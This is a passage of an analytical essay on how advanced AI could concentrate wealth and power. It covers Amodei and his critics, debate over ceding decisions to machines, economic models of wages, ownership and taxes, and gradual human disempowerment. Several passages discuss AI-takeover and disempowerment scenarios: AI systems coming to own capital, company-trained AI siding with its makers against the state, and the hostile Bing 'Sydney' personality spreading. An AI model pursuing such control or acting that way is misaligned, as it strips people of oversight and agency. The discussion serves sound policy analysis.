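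By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He rejects giving up the technology altogether, partly because that could leave it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which followed in November, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and insists that the size of the risks depends on what builders and governments choose to do.

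In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but doesn't think Amodei should be in charge of the remedy. Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei was very concerned about these dangers, but not enough to delay the share sale. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of his company by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to bank regulation. Karpf replied that banks heed their regulators because the government can punish them.

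Karpf's objection doesn't refute Amodei's warning. If anything, it makes the warning more serious, because it means even an executive who sees the danger can't be relied on to act against his company's interest. The objection does weaken the case for any plan under which AI companies restrain one another voluntarily.

### Whether to hand decisions to machines

In late November, AI companies began quarreling publicly over Kaczynski's first case, in which machines make the decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their usual example is the self-driving car. Once such cars are clearly safer than human drivers, they say, it makes sense for people to drive much less. If AI becomes better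 than people at curing diseases and preventing disasters, they argue, refusing to let it take over starts to look irrational or even unethical.

Mills collected remarks by Amodei that suggest the same. Amodei said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research teams and give orders to humans, and in an essay that year he imagined an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward people for. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would. An old slide about Anthropic's product vision that came out in a lawsuit describes a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

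Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk, who also builds AI, expects superintelligence to make humans "like pet Labradors", much as Samuel Butler predicted in 1863. But Musk has backed brain implants that might help people keep up.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rival executives of speaking in slogans, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits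 Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

The remarks and the denial are compatible, since a city can let software run its traffic lights and still vote to replace the software. But the democratic oversight Amodei relies on works only if voters can still judge and overrule systems much cleverer than they are.

Some people in the AI industry no longer expect humans to stay in charge. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who thinks that once superintelligence exists, the only option left is permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it was better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society, and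 urged them to reject it. He said the consensus exists because people share a feeling that the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*).

Ball's impression and Teslo's conversation don't show how common the view is, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. Still, if the people building AI are resigned to this outcome, they could help bring it about, because people who think it is inevitable have little reason to design against it. The quarrel also doesn't settle which humans would rule if humans kept control.

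### The permanent underclass

Kaczynski's second case has returned under a new name. In Silicon Valley, "permanent underclass" refers to people who own little when AI replaces human labour and can never rise afterwards. On this theory, everyone has a few years left to get rich.

Jasmine Sun spent two and a half months reporting on the idea that AI will create a permanent underclass, and interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy experts (Sun 2026, *Notes on AI, Labor, and China*). She found engineers, investors and founders of every political persuasion who expected AI to take away ordinary workers' economic leverage and shift wealth and power to AI companies and existing owners of capital. A 23-year-old founder told her that year was a human's "last chance to be a part of the innovation". She adds that most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass.

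In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander explains why economic positions might freeze. If AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can rise by getting a better job or founding a business. Everyone also gets equally good investment advice from AI, so everyone earns the same return. Suppose one family has $10,000, another has $10 million, and both fortunes double every year. After ten years the first has about $10 million and the second about $10 billion. The poorer family is now rich by today's standards, but the other is still a thousand times richer, and a family that started with nothing still has nothing. This assumes that nobody taxes the returns or gives them away, and that everyone spends them at the same rate.

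Alexander doesn't think this future is likely. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes it as a narrow possibility between two much larger ones, total annihilation and plenty. Even in that future, he jokes, the worst that could happen to his readers is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies, since Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. But the moon would be a gift, and owning it would give the reader no more influence over Amodei than before.

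The blogger Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that the rich wouldn't be safe either. Borretti assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work better and more cheaply than people, and pictures society as a pyramid. AI systems do the work at the bottom, the state has the weapons at the top, and a thin layer of shareholders sits between them. The shareholders no longer manage anything, because AI does that too. They have only their legal titles, which are worthless if the state stops respecting them.

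Then a war begins, and the state wants their factories. Governments have usually respected property partly because people work less hard if they expect to lose the proceeds. An obedient AI goes on working for whoever takes over, so the state loses nothing by seizing the companies. In the last stage, the state's human leaders lose power too. They are slow and need sleep, and a country that leaves its military decisions to AI will beat one that waits for its president to decide. The leaders keep their titles but only approve what the AI proposes. *against the permanent underclass*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar doubt about the owners, who would need somebody to protect their property and keep the computers running.

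Borretti presents Kaczynski's two alternatives as successive stages. A small elite rules first, then loses its power to the machines because of competition between states. If so, joining the elite only delays a person's loss of power.

The middle stage of Borretti's argument is the weakest. It assumes that the rich have little political power of their own, and Borretti concedes that he probably won't convince anyone of this in a single post. It also assumes that the companies' AI systems would obey the state when it seizes the companies, but a company could train its systems to side with the company. Borretti replies that the state wouldn't let companies own autonomous weapons. But if those same companies supplied the AI that ran the army, it would be unclear whether they or the state controlled the army's weapons. The last stage also has a gap, because rival governments that saw where the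 race was leading would have a strong shared reason to limit it, as they have limited some nuclear weapons.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that people who talk of a permanent underclass assume law and democracy merely serve owners. Legislatures elected by people with little property have taxed the rich, broken up monopolies and protected workers from their employers. Borretti could answer that they succeeded because the rich still needed workers, soldiers and customers. If courts and elections have some power of their own, most people could stop working without losing their standing as citizens. But if that power comes from the rich needing other people, it will run out as that need disappears, though perhaps slowly.

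City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, a reply to Sun, denies that a permanent underclass is coming but warns that an AI-funded basic income or a jobs guarantee could create one. The argument is about how handouts affect the people who receive them. It overlaps with the fear that people who live on handouts will have no leverage, though the two sides would draw opposite conclusions about policy.

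The phrase "permanent underclass" also covers less than its users often suppose. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026), a later survey of outcomes, places the permanent underclass in a world where AI automates almost all jobs without becoming superintelligent. It places concentration of power in a different world, where a few superintelligent systems do whatever their operators intend. People in the first world lose their wages and their chance to rise, but a tax could repair much of the damage. In the second, they face rulers with overwhelming force, and there might be nobody able to collect such a tax.

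### Critics outside the companies

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology "prophets" of spreading the story that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. People who believe this story will give the prophets more power, so talk of a future concentration of power is already helping to concentrate it.

Inevitability is a common theme. According to Sun, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, wrote that people can only choose whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. The second half of the charge fits some executives less well. Amodei is asking for laws that would bind his own company, although critics suspect that they would also hold back its competitors. A story can also be true even if it benefits the people who tell it, just as a forecast of a cold winter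 can be right even though oil companies would gain from the cold.

Other critics' arguments don't depend on superintelligence. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, thinks AI could gradually erode liberal democracy by working exactly as intended, without a coup or a machine rebellion. It would only have to amplify the existing concentration of capital, and it could do so while making most people better off for a time. The economist Paul Krugman adds that much depends on the society AI arrives in. He thinks the damage would probably have been limited in the America of the 1950s and 1960s, which had steeply progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy. Instead, AI has arrived when a handful of billionaires already have enormous wealth and political influence. Krugman's comparison supports Krier's view in that laws once restrained owners, but it also supports Krier's opponents, because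 owners later got many of those laws changed.

Joel Kotkin, an American writer on cities and class, described the same society in *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020), before the current AI boom. He sees a new aristocracy of technology and finance, supported by a "clerisy" of academics, journalists and officials who justify it, as the clergy did in the Middle Ages. Below them, a middle class of small property owners is shrinking and a class of propertyless workers is growing. "Techno-feudalism" has since become a popular name for rule by technology companies. But the future may be worse than the comparison suggests. A medieval lord's land was worth very little without peasants to farm it, so even serfs had some leverage through their labor, which people might lose if AI could do their work.

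Religious critics base their arguments on what a human being is. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, signed on 15 May 2026, concerns "preserving the human person in the age of artificial intelligence", according to Wikipedia's article on it. On the same date in 1891, Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, which responded to the Industrial Revolution by defending workers' right to form associations and to earn enough to live on. Leo XIV cited that encyclical when he explained his choice of name in 2025, and said that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. Workers' associations get most of their strength from being able to stop work, so if AI can do that work instead, a church that wants to protect labour may have to find another way to do so. In November, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, appealed to Genesis when he told Axios that God gave dominion over the earth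 to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

### How far to trust the witnesses

People who build AI have seen systems that the public hasn't, so their testimony about what AI can do is valuable, but they have no special authority on how it will affect democracy. The physicist Langer knew a good deal about uranium, but his prediction that household reactors would abolish social classes failed because of engineering problems, costs, protests and politics, most of which lay outside his field.

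Insiders also have money at stake, but that doesn't always give them a reason to sound alarmed. A company that needs investors benefits from making its machines seem powerful, so it has reason to cite figures like $30 trillion, but it could suffer if the public thinks those machines will make most people poor and powerless. Sun found that people in the industry were generally more worried about jobs in private, and "suddenly became optimists" when she turned on the microphone. According to several of her sources, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, gave low priority to research that might produce unflattering results. Lehane says he wanted work that would inform policy. If the warnings about jobs were only marketing, one would expect insiders to sound more worried in public than in private.

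It seems reasonable to discount executives' claims about how powerful their products are until someone else has tested them, and to give more weight to their admissions that the products could harm the public or that their companies are dangerous. Private fear can still be mistaken. Sun's interviewees live in the same city, read the same blogs and believe they are building the most important technology in history. In notes on a podcast interview with Sun, Qureshi reports that some AI researchers are working partly to secure their own future in case a permanent underclass emerges, and people who have arranged their careers around a prediction may be slow to notice evidence against it.

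Critics also have commitments that could shape their views. Butterick discovered in 2022 that AI companies had used his works as training data. Kotkin has championed the suburban middle class for decades, and Karpf has regularly critiqued the manifestos of technology executives. These commitments don't make their arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's share price doesn't make Amodei's wrong. Critics have tended to make a different mistake from insiders by assuming that a capability that hasn't arrived never will.

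Kaczynski, Altman, Amodei and Butterick agree about little else, but they all expect that replacing human work would move power towards whoever owns or controls the machines. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim because their aims are so different. Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial society, and Altman wants to build superintelligence. But not everyone who has made the argument reached it independently. Joy got it from Kurzweil's book, and Kurzweil got it from Kaczynski.

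Many technology enthusiasts and critics also deny that the outcome is fixed. Karpf writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and Amodei says the risks depend on human choices. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research institute on the effects of AI, told Sun that a permanent underclass is "basically a societal choice". He would like society to use AI companies' future earnings to employ far more teachers and nurses and pay them much better. When Sun asked whether his institute planned to lobby for anything of the kind, he called policy advocacy "the end of a very, very long chain of work".

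## Economic models of wages and ownership when AI can do most work

Economists have built models to work out when people would lose income and bargaining power if AI could do their work, a loss that technology executives and their critics mostly take for granted. The models can't predict whether AI will get that far, but they can show which assumptions lead to falling wages, and some reasonable assumptions lead to rising wages instead.

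### How AI limits pay

Suppose an economy makes everything with capital such as buildings and machines (K), human labour (L) and AI labour (A). Economists write the relation between these inputs and total output (Y) as a production function. A very simple one is:

Y = F(K, L + bA)

L is hours of human work, A is hours of AI work, and b is the number of human hours that one hour of AI work replaces. The function F means that output rises with both capital and total work. Adding L to bA means that AI can do the same jobs as people, and that employers don't care which does a job.

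Suppose an hour of AI work costs $2 and replaces four hours of human bookkeeping, so b is 4. An employer would then pay a human bookkeeper at most $2 for those four hours, or 50 cents an hour. More generally, if an hour of AI work costs p, the human wage can't stay above p/b, because employers would switch to AI until the people who still wanted the work accepted less. This limit falls whenever AI gets cheaper or better.

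When AI can do most work, more capital does not raise wages as long as companies can keep adding AI at the same price. Capital usually raises wages because a worker with a better machine produces more. But better machines also make AI more productive, so companies will add more AI instead of paying people more.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a more general formula in which AI can be a tool or a partial or complete replacement for people. They too expect that workers whose jobs AI can do entirely will earn only what it costs to have AI do those jobs.

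### When wages hold up

The limit applies only to work that AI can do. If building a house takes ten tasks, and AI can do nine for almost nothing but only people can do the roofing, buyers still need roofers and can pay them what they used to pay everyone else. In the partial-automation case that Growiec and colleagues consider, AI's share of income rises for a while, then shrinks towards zero as labour's share recovers, because AI becomes plentiful while human work stays scarce. That recovery is an average across workers, however, and a bookkeeper who can't learn roofing might not benefit from it.

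*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models what happens to wages as machines take over increasingly complex tasks. The outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to the build-up of capital. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work left for people, and wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation crowds people into the remaining tasks faster than new capital raises demand for their work. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that workers are safe, since in this model they can come before a collapse.

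People may also want a human to do some jobs even if a machine could. If owners of capital always spent a tenth of their income on human nurses, waiters and musicians, workers would get about a tenth of national income however cheap machines became. The economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel accept in their December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, that some jobs may be "intrinsically human". But they argue that labour's share of income can still become tiny if customers see the machine's version as a fairly good substitute, because customers then won't shift their spending to the human version as machine-made goods become abundant. Nobody knows how strongly people will prefer human workers once machines can do these jobs well.

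### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer fears about automation with the theory of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because typing takes time she could spend practicing law. Similarly, AI could be better than people at everything and still leave them some work if there isn't enough computing power to do it all.

Suppose a certain computer can, in an hour, either produce medical research worth $100 or do the bookkeeping a person would do in ten hours. Using it for bookkeeping means giving up $100 of research, so its owner would pay people up to $10 an hour to keep the books instead. Now suppose companies build so many computers that another hour of research is worth only $1. They would then pay a bookkeeper at most 10 cents an hour. People still have a comparative advantage in bookkeeping, but the wage is too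 low to live on.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version of this reply from Paul Crowley, who asks why anyone would employ him if AI could do everything he does better, faster and for less than the cost of his food. Someone might still employ him at a wage too low to feed him, but that assumes employing him costs nothing beyond his pay. Workers also need supervision and make mistakes, and if those costs exceed the value of the work, the most an employer could offer is zero. Food might also become more expensive if robot industries outbid people for land and energy, as Hans Moravec feared.

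*We Won't Be Missed* (2025), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, models the long run on the assumption that computers can do all economically valuable work. It distinguishes work that growth depends on from work that is merely useful. As computing power expands, machines take over all the work that growth depends on, though people may keep some of the rest. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Wages needn't be low in this model if imitating a human brain takes a lot of computing power. But output would hardly change if everyone stopped working, so a strike would give workers very little leverage.

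### An illustrative example

This example uses round numbers that don't describe any real country. Labour gets 60% of national income and capital gets 40%. The poorer half of the population earns 20% of wages and owns 2% of capital, so it gets 12% of national income from wages (20% of 60%) and 0.8% from capital (2% of 40%), or 12.8% in total. If labour's share falls to 5%, capital's rises to 95%, and the poorer half's shares of wages and capital stay the same, it gets 1% of national income from wages and 1.9% from capital, or 2.9% in total.

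The table shows incomes in units that make total income 100 at the start.

| | Before | Labour's share falls to 5% | Output also grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half: wages | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Poorer half: capital | 0.8 | 1.9 | 19 |
| Poorer half: total | 12.8 | 2.9 | 29 |
| Richer half: total | 87.2 | 97.1 | 971 |

With tenfold growth, the poorer half's income more than doubles, from 12.8 to 29, even though its share of the total falls by more than three-quarters. Output would have to reach about 4.4 times its original level for the poorer half to earn as much as before. At 10% growth a year, that would take roughly 16 years.

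The doubling comes entirely from capital. Wages in the poorer half fall from 12 to 10, so someone who owns nothing becomes about a sixth poorer even though the economy is ten times as large. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

People can be outranked without being poor. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth, with no ageing or disease, even if other people owned galaxies. This is reasonable if he only wants things the economy can make more of. But things in fixed supply, such as land in a particular place or a politician's time, go to the highest bidder. In the example, the poorer half's share of the money available for bidding falls from 12.8% to 2.9%, so it would get less of these things even after its income had doubled. Mowshowitz also thinks people are often right to be wary of inequality,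 because wealth turns into power.

Many people in the richer half would lose rank too. The economist Branko Milanović uses the word "homoploutia" for a society in which the same people have both the highest-paid jobs and the most capital. Surgeons, lawyers and executives can belong to that elite because they invest part of their large salaries. If AI did their jobs, those with large fortunes would stay rich, but those who had lived mostly on their salaries would drop out of the elite, and a good degree would no longer help people join it.

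### Whether ownership would keep concentrating

In the example, the poorer half's share of capital stays at 2%, but Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become increasingly unequal. To explain why this hasn't already happened, they compare owners of capital to owners of wells in a desert. Anyone who digs another well gets richer, but if all the owners keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits. Machines have worked the same way, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers. Accumulating capital therefore made labour scarce and raised wages. For this reason, Trammell and Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to claim in 2013 that inequality has always tended to grow in this way. Robots would remove this limit on inequality because they can use the extra tools themselves.

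Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. But the poorer half of Americans keep about half of their wealth in housing, which can't be used for automated production. The richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the bottom half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

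The gap could then keep growing. Scott Alexander's example of the permanent underclass assumed that all fortunes grow at the same rate, but Trammell and Patel point out that the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. If one fortune grew by 25% a year and another by 20%, the ratio between them would grow almost eightfold in 50 years. The rich earn higher returns partly because many of the fastest-growing companies sell shares only to large private investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Poor countries would also fall behind, because so far they have caught up mainly by putting cheap labour to better use.

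In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) objects that labour's share of income can fall a long way without reaching zero. It would reach zero only if people had no advantage in any task, or if capital grew without limit. People keep investing only while the return makes waiting worthwhile, perhaps 3–5% a year after the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. If land or energy runs short, returns will eventually drop below that. Rapid progress also lowers returns, because next year's AI makes this year's chips less valuable. Albrecht thinks capital's share might level off at 60% or 80%.

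This is a good objection to the extreme forecast, but the poorer half would still do badly under the milder outcome. If capital took 80% of income in the example above, the poorer half would get 5.6% instead of 12.8%. Workers would keep some leverage in Albrecht's version, because an economy that pays them a fifth of its income presumably still needs them.

Other critics think Trammell and Patel are too optimistic. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who named gradual disempowerment, replied that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment sooner than people could. Mowshowitz asks why anyone would expect property rights to survive such a change. Growiec and colleagues include a case in which AI systems keep a growing part of the income from capital and reinvest it. Inequality among humans might then be fairly low, since they would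 be sharing a small and shrinking part of the economy, and measures of that inequality wouldn't show that people as a whole were losing out to AI systems.

### Saving before AI arrives

The young founders who want to get rich before a permanent underclass forms are behaving like the households in one economic model. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will one day replace all human labour, and that households will then receive AI labour according to their wealth at that time. A parameter, λ, sets how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. If λ is 1, a household with twice as much wealth gets twice as much AI labour, and if λ is 2, four times as much.

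Each household in the model therefore has a reason to save more now. But the total amount of AI labour is fixed, so when everyone saves more, they all give up spending and nobody gets a larger share. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each household's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Households also become reluctant to lend, because they want to own capital when AI arrives. With λ at 1, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% if wealth does not affect a household's share of AI labour.

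Those rates depend on the strong assumptions that productivity grows by 30% a year once AI arrives and that all households share the expectations of people who follow AI closely. Maresca doubts that the average household does. Ordinary interest rates in the real world could mean that most savers aren't thinking about AI. The fixed supply of AI labour is also unrealistic, since companies can build more computers. Maresca chose it to separate the competition for shares from the growth of the total.

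### Whether profits must pool in a few companies

Concentrated ownership of capital doesn't by itself put a handful of AI companies in charge, but that outcome would be more likely if AI were a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) also see features of one in machine learning in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Training a leading model costs a lot and answering each question costs little, which favours the company with the most customers. Those customers also produce data that could improve the next model and attract more customers.

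Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that catching up with the leading AI company costs much less than being first. GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million. That figure excludes earlier research, but competitors can now use the results. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. Each further improvement also takes far more computing power than the last, so a rival can get close to the best model for a fraction of the cost. They also say companies now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that data from customers' conversations is of little use for this.

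In one scenario for 2045, the world economy has grown by 10% a year to $672 trillion. Four AI companies take in $10 trillion each, but competition keeps their profit margins at 1%, about the same as a grocery store's. Each makes $100 billion in profit, a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profits are today.

This is a strong argument against assuming that whoever makes the best model will own everything. However, it depends on followers staying only a few months behind, and in an intelligence explosion even a few months could be a huge lead. Competition also lowers the price of AI, which can reduce wages. In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), and later that year it charged $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. If the price of AI work falls eightfold, so does the most that people can earn by doing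 the same work. A monopolist who kept AI expensive would leave more room for human wages. Lower prices help people as customers, but only if they still have an income.

Goldstein and Salib concede that a company with a hold on chips or cloud computing might capture the gains that model makers compete away. The model of Growiec and colleagues gives a reason to expect this. Software is easy to copy, while chips and robots take time and materials to build. In their model, once AI can do all the essential work, hardware becomes the bottleneck and the share of income that goes to physical capital approaches 100%. The share that goes to AI software approaches zero, after a possible boom.

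Large profits give a government more to tax if it wants to share the gains from AI. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a model in which profits shrink as the number of competitors grows. They shrink most when an industry goes from one company to a few, and going from ten to 25 makes little difference. A concentrated industry therefore makes it easier to fund payments to everyone, but it also makes customers and other businesses depend on a few suppliers, who would be in a good position to fight the tax.

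### Taxes and shared ownership

Governments rely heavily on taxing work, which would raise little money if labour's share of income became very small. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive a formula for the most a government can collect by taxing labour. If people respond moderately to taxes (an elasticity of 0.5), the maximum falls from about 46% of national income when labour gets 60% of that income to about 5% when labour gets 5%.

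Growiec and colleagues compare the main alternatives in one model. In each of the tax and permit schemes, the government pays the proceeds to everyone in equal amounts, as a universal basic income. Universal basic capital instead gives everyone a share in the capital itself, much as the Australians in *Manna* own equal shares of the robots. These are the long-run results if AI does all the essential work and remains under human control:

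| Remedy | Effect on who owns capital | Effect on income inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | More equal | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | None | Lower |
| Permits to build computers and robots, which the state auctions | None | Lower |
| Tax on land or energy | None | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | None | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI software | None | None |

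The model gives only the direction of each effect because it leaves out how people and markets would react, but the example above can give a rough idea of size. If labour's share is 5% and the government takes 30% of the income from capital and divides it equally among everyone, the poorer half's share of national income rises from 2.9% to 16.6%. It rises by the same amount if the government instead puts 30% of all capital into equal personal holdings. Under the first policy, however, the existing owners still control all the capital, and the poorer half depends on the government continuing to pay. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their holdings, because otherwise ownership would soon concentrate again.

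Taxing capital is hard when its owners can move it. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which then raises its tax on capital. If the investor earns 5% a year and puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in around a decade. At returns of 100%, this takes no more than a year. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, since they wouldn't need local workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep tax on capital would need international agreement. They expect agreement to be harder to get than it is now, because the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others combined. Land can't move, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so taxing them can't raise much more than that.

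Albrecht warns that taxes on capital would hurt workers during the transition, while they still need machines to be productive. Less investment means fewer machines and lower wages. This is right for machines that help people work, but a tax on machines that replace people also raises the price of having AI do a job, and so raises the most an employer would pay a person to do it.

Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing fully autonomous AI to harvesting fish. Catching too many now leaves fewer to breed, and taxing AI heavily now leaves less to reinvest, so the best tax rate depends on how much people care about the future. For the earlier period, when people still do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxes on consumption.

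A token tax is a charge on the use of AI models. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) calls for research on a version that taxes a percentage of what companies bill for tokens. At a 10% rate, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. Cloud computing companies would check the token counts, since they run the models and can see how much computing a customer uses. The government of the country where people use the AI would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

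The table's poor result for software taxes counts against a token tax, but less than it seems to. Growiec and colleagues separate software from hardware, whereas the price of tokens covers chips and electricity as well as software, so part of a token tax would fall on the hardware that becomes valuable in their model. A bigger weakness is that Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI services sold between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI might then pay no token tax on that AI.

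Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry that a government could simply stop handing out money. They suggest giving each person a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could switch on or lease to someone else. Like workers, people could refuse to supply what the economy needs. (Wang is Meta's Alexandr Wang, and Schmidt used to run Google.)

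The proposal fits the finding that hardware would be the scarce input, and it directly addresses people's lack of leverage, which cash payments don't. One person withholding computing power would have as little effect as one worker striking, so people would have to act together. The keys would also have to cover new computers as they replaced old ones, because AI chips lose about 30% of their value each year, according to a study that Trammell and Patel cite. The hardest problem is that the computers, unlike a striking worker's labour, would stay in somebody else's building, and whoever controlled the building could try to bypass the keys.

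## How people could lose political influence when their work is no longer needed

The computing keys that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would give people leverage by design. People now get leverage from their work, taxes and military service, and governments have to take it into account even between elections. Several writers have examined how losing this leverage could affect people's political influence.

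### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that markets, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People keep these systems serving them partly on purpose, by voting, boycotting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence the systems without meaning to, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. For example, a government that ruined all its taxpayers would lose its tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this second kind of influence because they have never lived without it.

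In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and pay for work about 60%, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Customers can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want money, and the customers earned the money they spend by doing work that other people wanted. If AI did the work, money would by default stop flowing to workers, and they would have less say in what the economy produces.

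Competition would push companies to replace workers with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, while each new human expert takes years to train. Employers must also follow safety rules and pay social contributions for people, but not for software. Once a job looks likely to disappear, fewer people train for it, which makes AI look even more attractive to employers.

States need people to pay taxes, to staff the army and police, and to write and apply the law. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the population they come from risks losing their support. Automated forces would remove that risk. AI could also draft and interpret laws to the point where few people could understand them without its help. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to word them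 and what existing law required.

Kulveit and colleagues make a less familiar argument about culture. They describe ideas and customs as competing to spread, and point out that until now they have spread only through people, so a creed that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, a creed could spread no matter how much it harmed people.

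Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it is weak evidence that culture can escape human control, because it first spread when people chose to share it.

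Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people may grow richer while their share of the decisions shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but live in states that other people run. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy.

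### From replaced workers to changed laws

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss in one area weakens people's means of repairing losses in others. Taken alone, each loss looks repairable, since the state can tax companies to support people who lose their wages, and people can vote out a government that neglects them. A hypothetical insurance company shows how these losses could reinforce one another.

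1. The company replaces 10,000 clerks with AI. Their wages become profit, and their union can no longer threaten to stop the payment of claims.
2. The government used to tax the clerks, and now gets more of its revenue from the company. Ministers have a new reason to keep the company happy.
3. Legislators propose that a person must review every rejected claim. The company spends part of its savings on lobbying and campaign donations to defeat the rule.
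4. It also pays for advertising and sponsors news outlets, which describe automated claims as faster and fairer. Some voters come to agree.
5. The rule fails. Other insurers now replace their own clerks, and the industry has more money for the next campaign and fewer employees to oppose it.

Nobody in this story is trying to disempower anyone, and the AI does exactly what the insurer asks. Parts of the story have already happened separately. For example, OpenAI's president has helped fund a group that campaigned against a candidate who wants to tax AI. Kulveit and colleagues also note that companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI own most of the largest social media sites.

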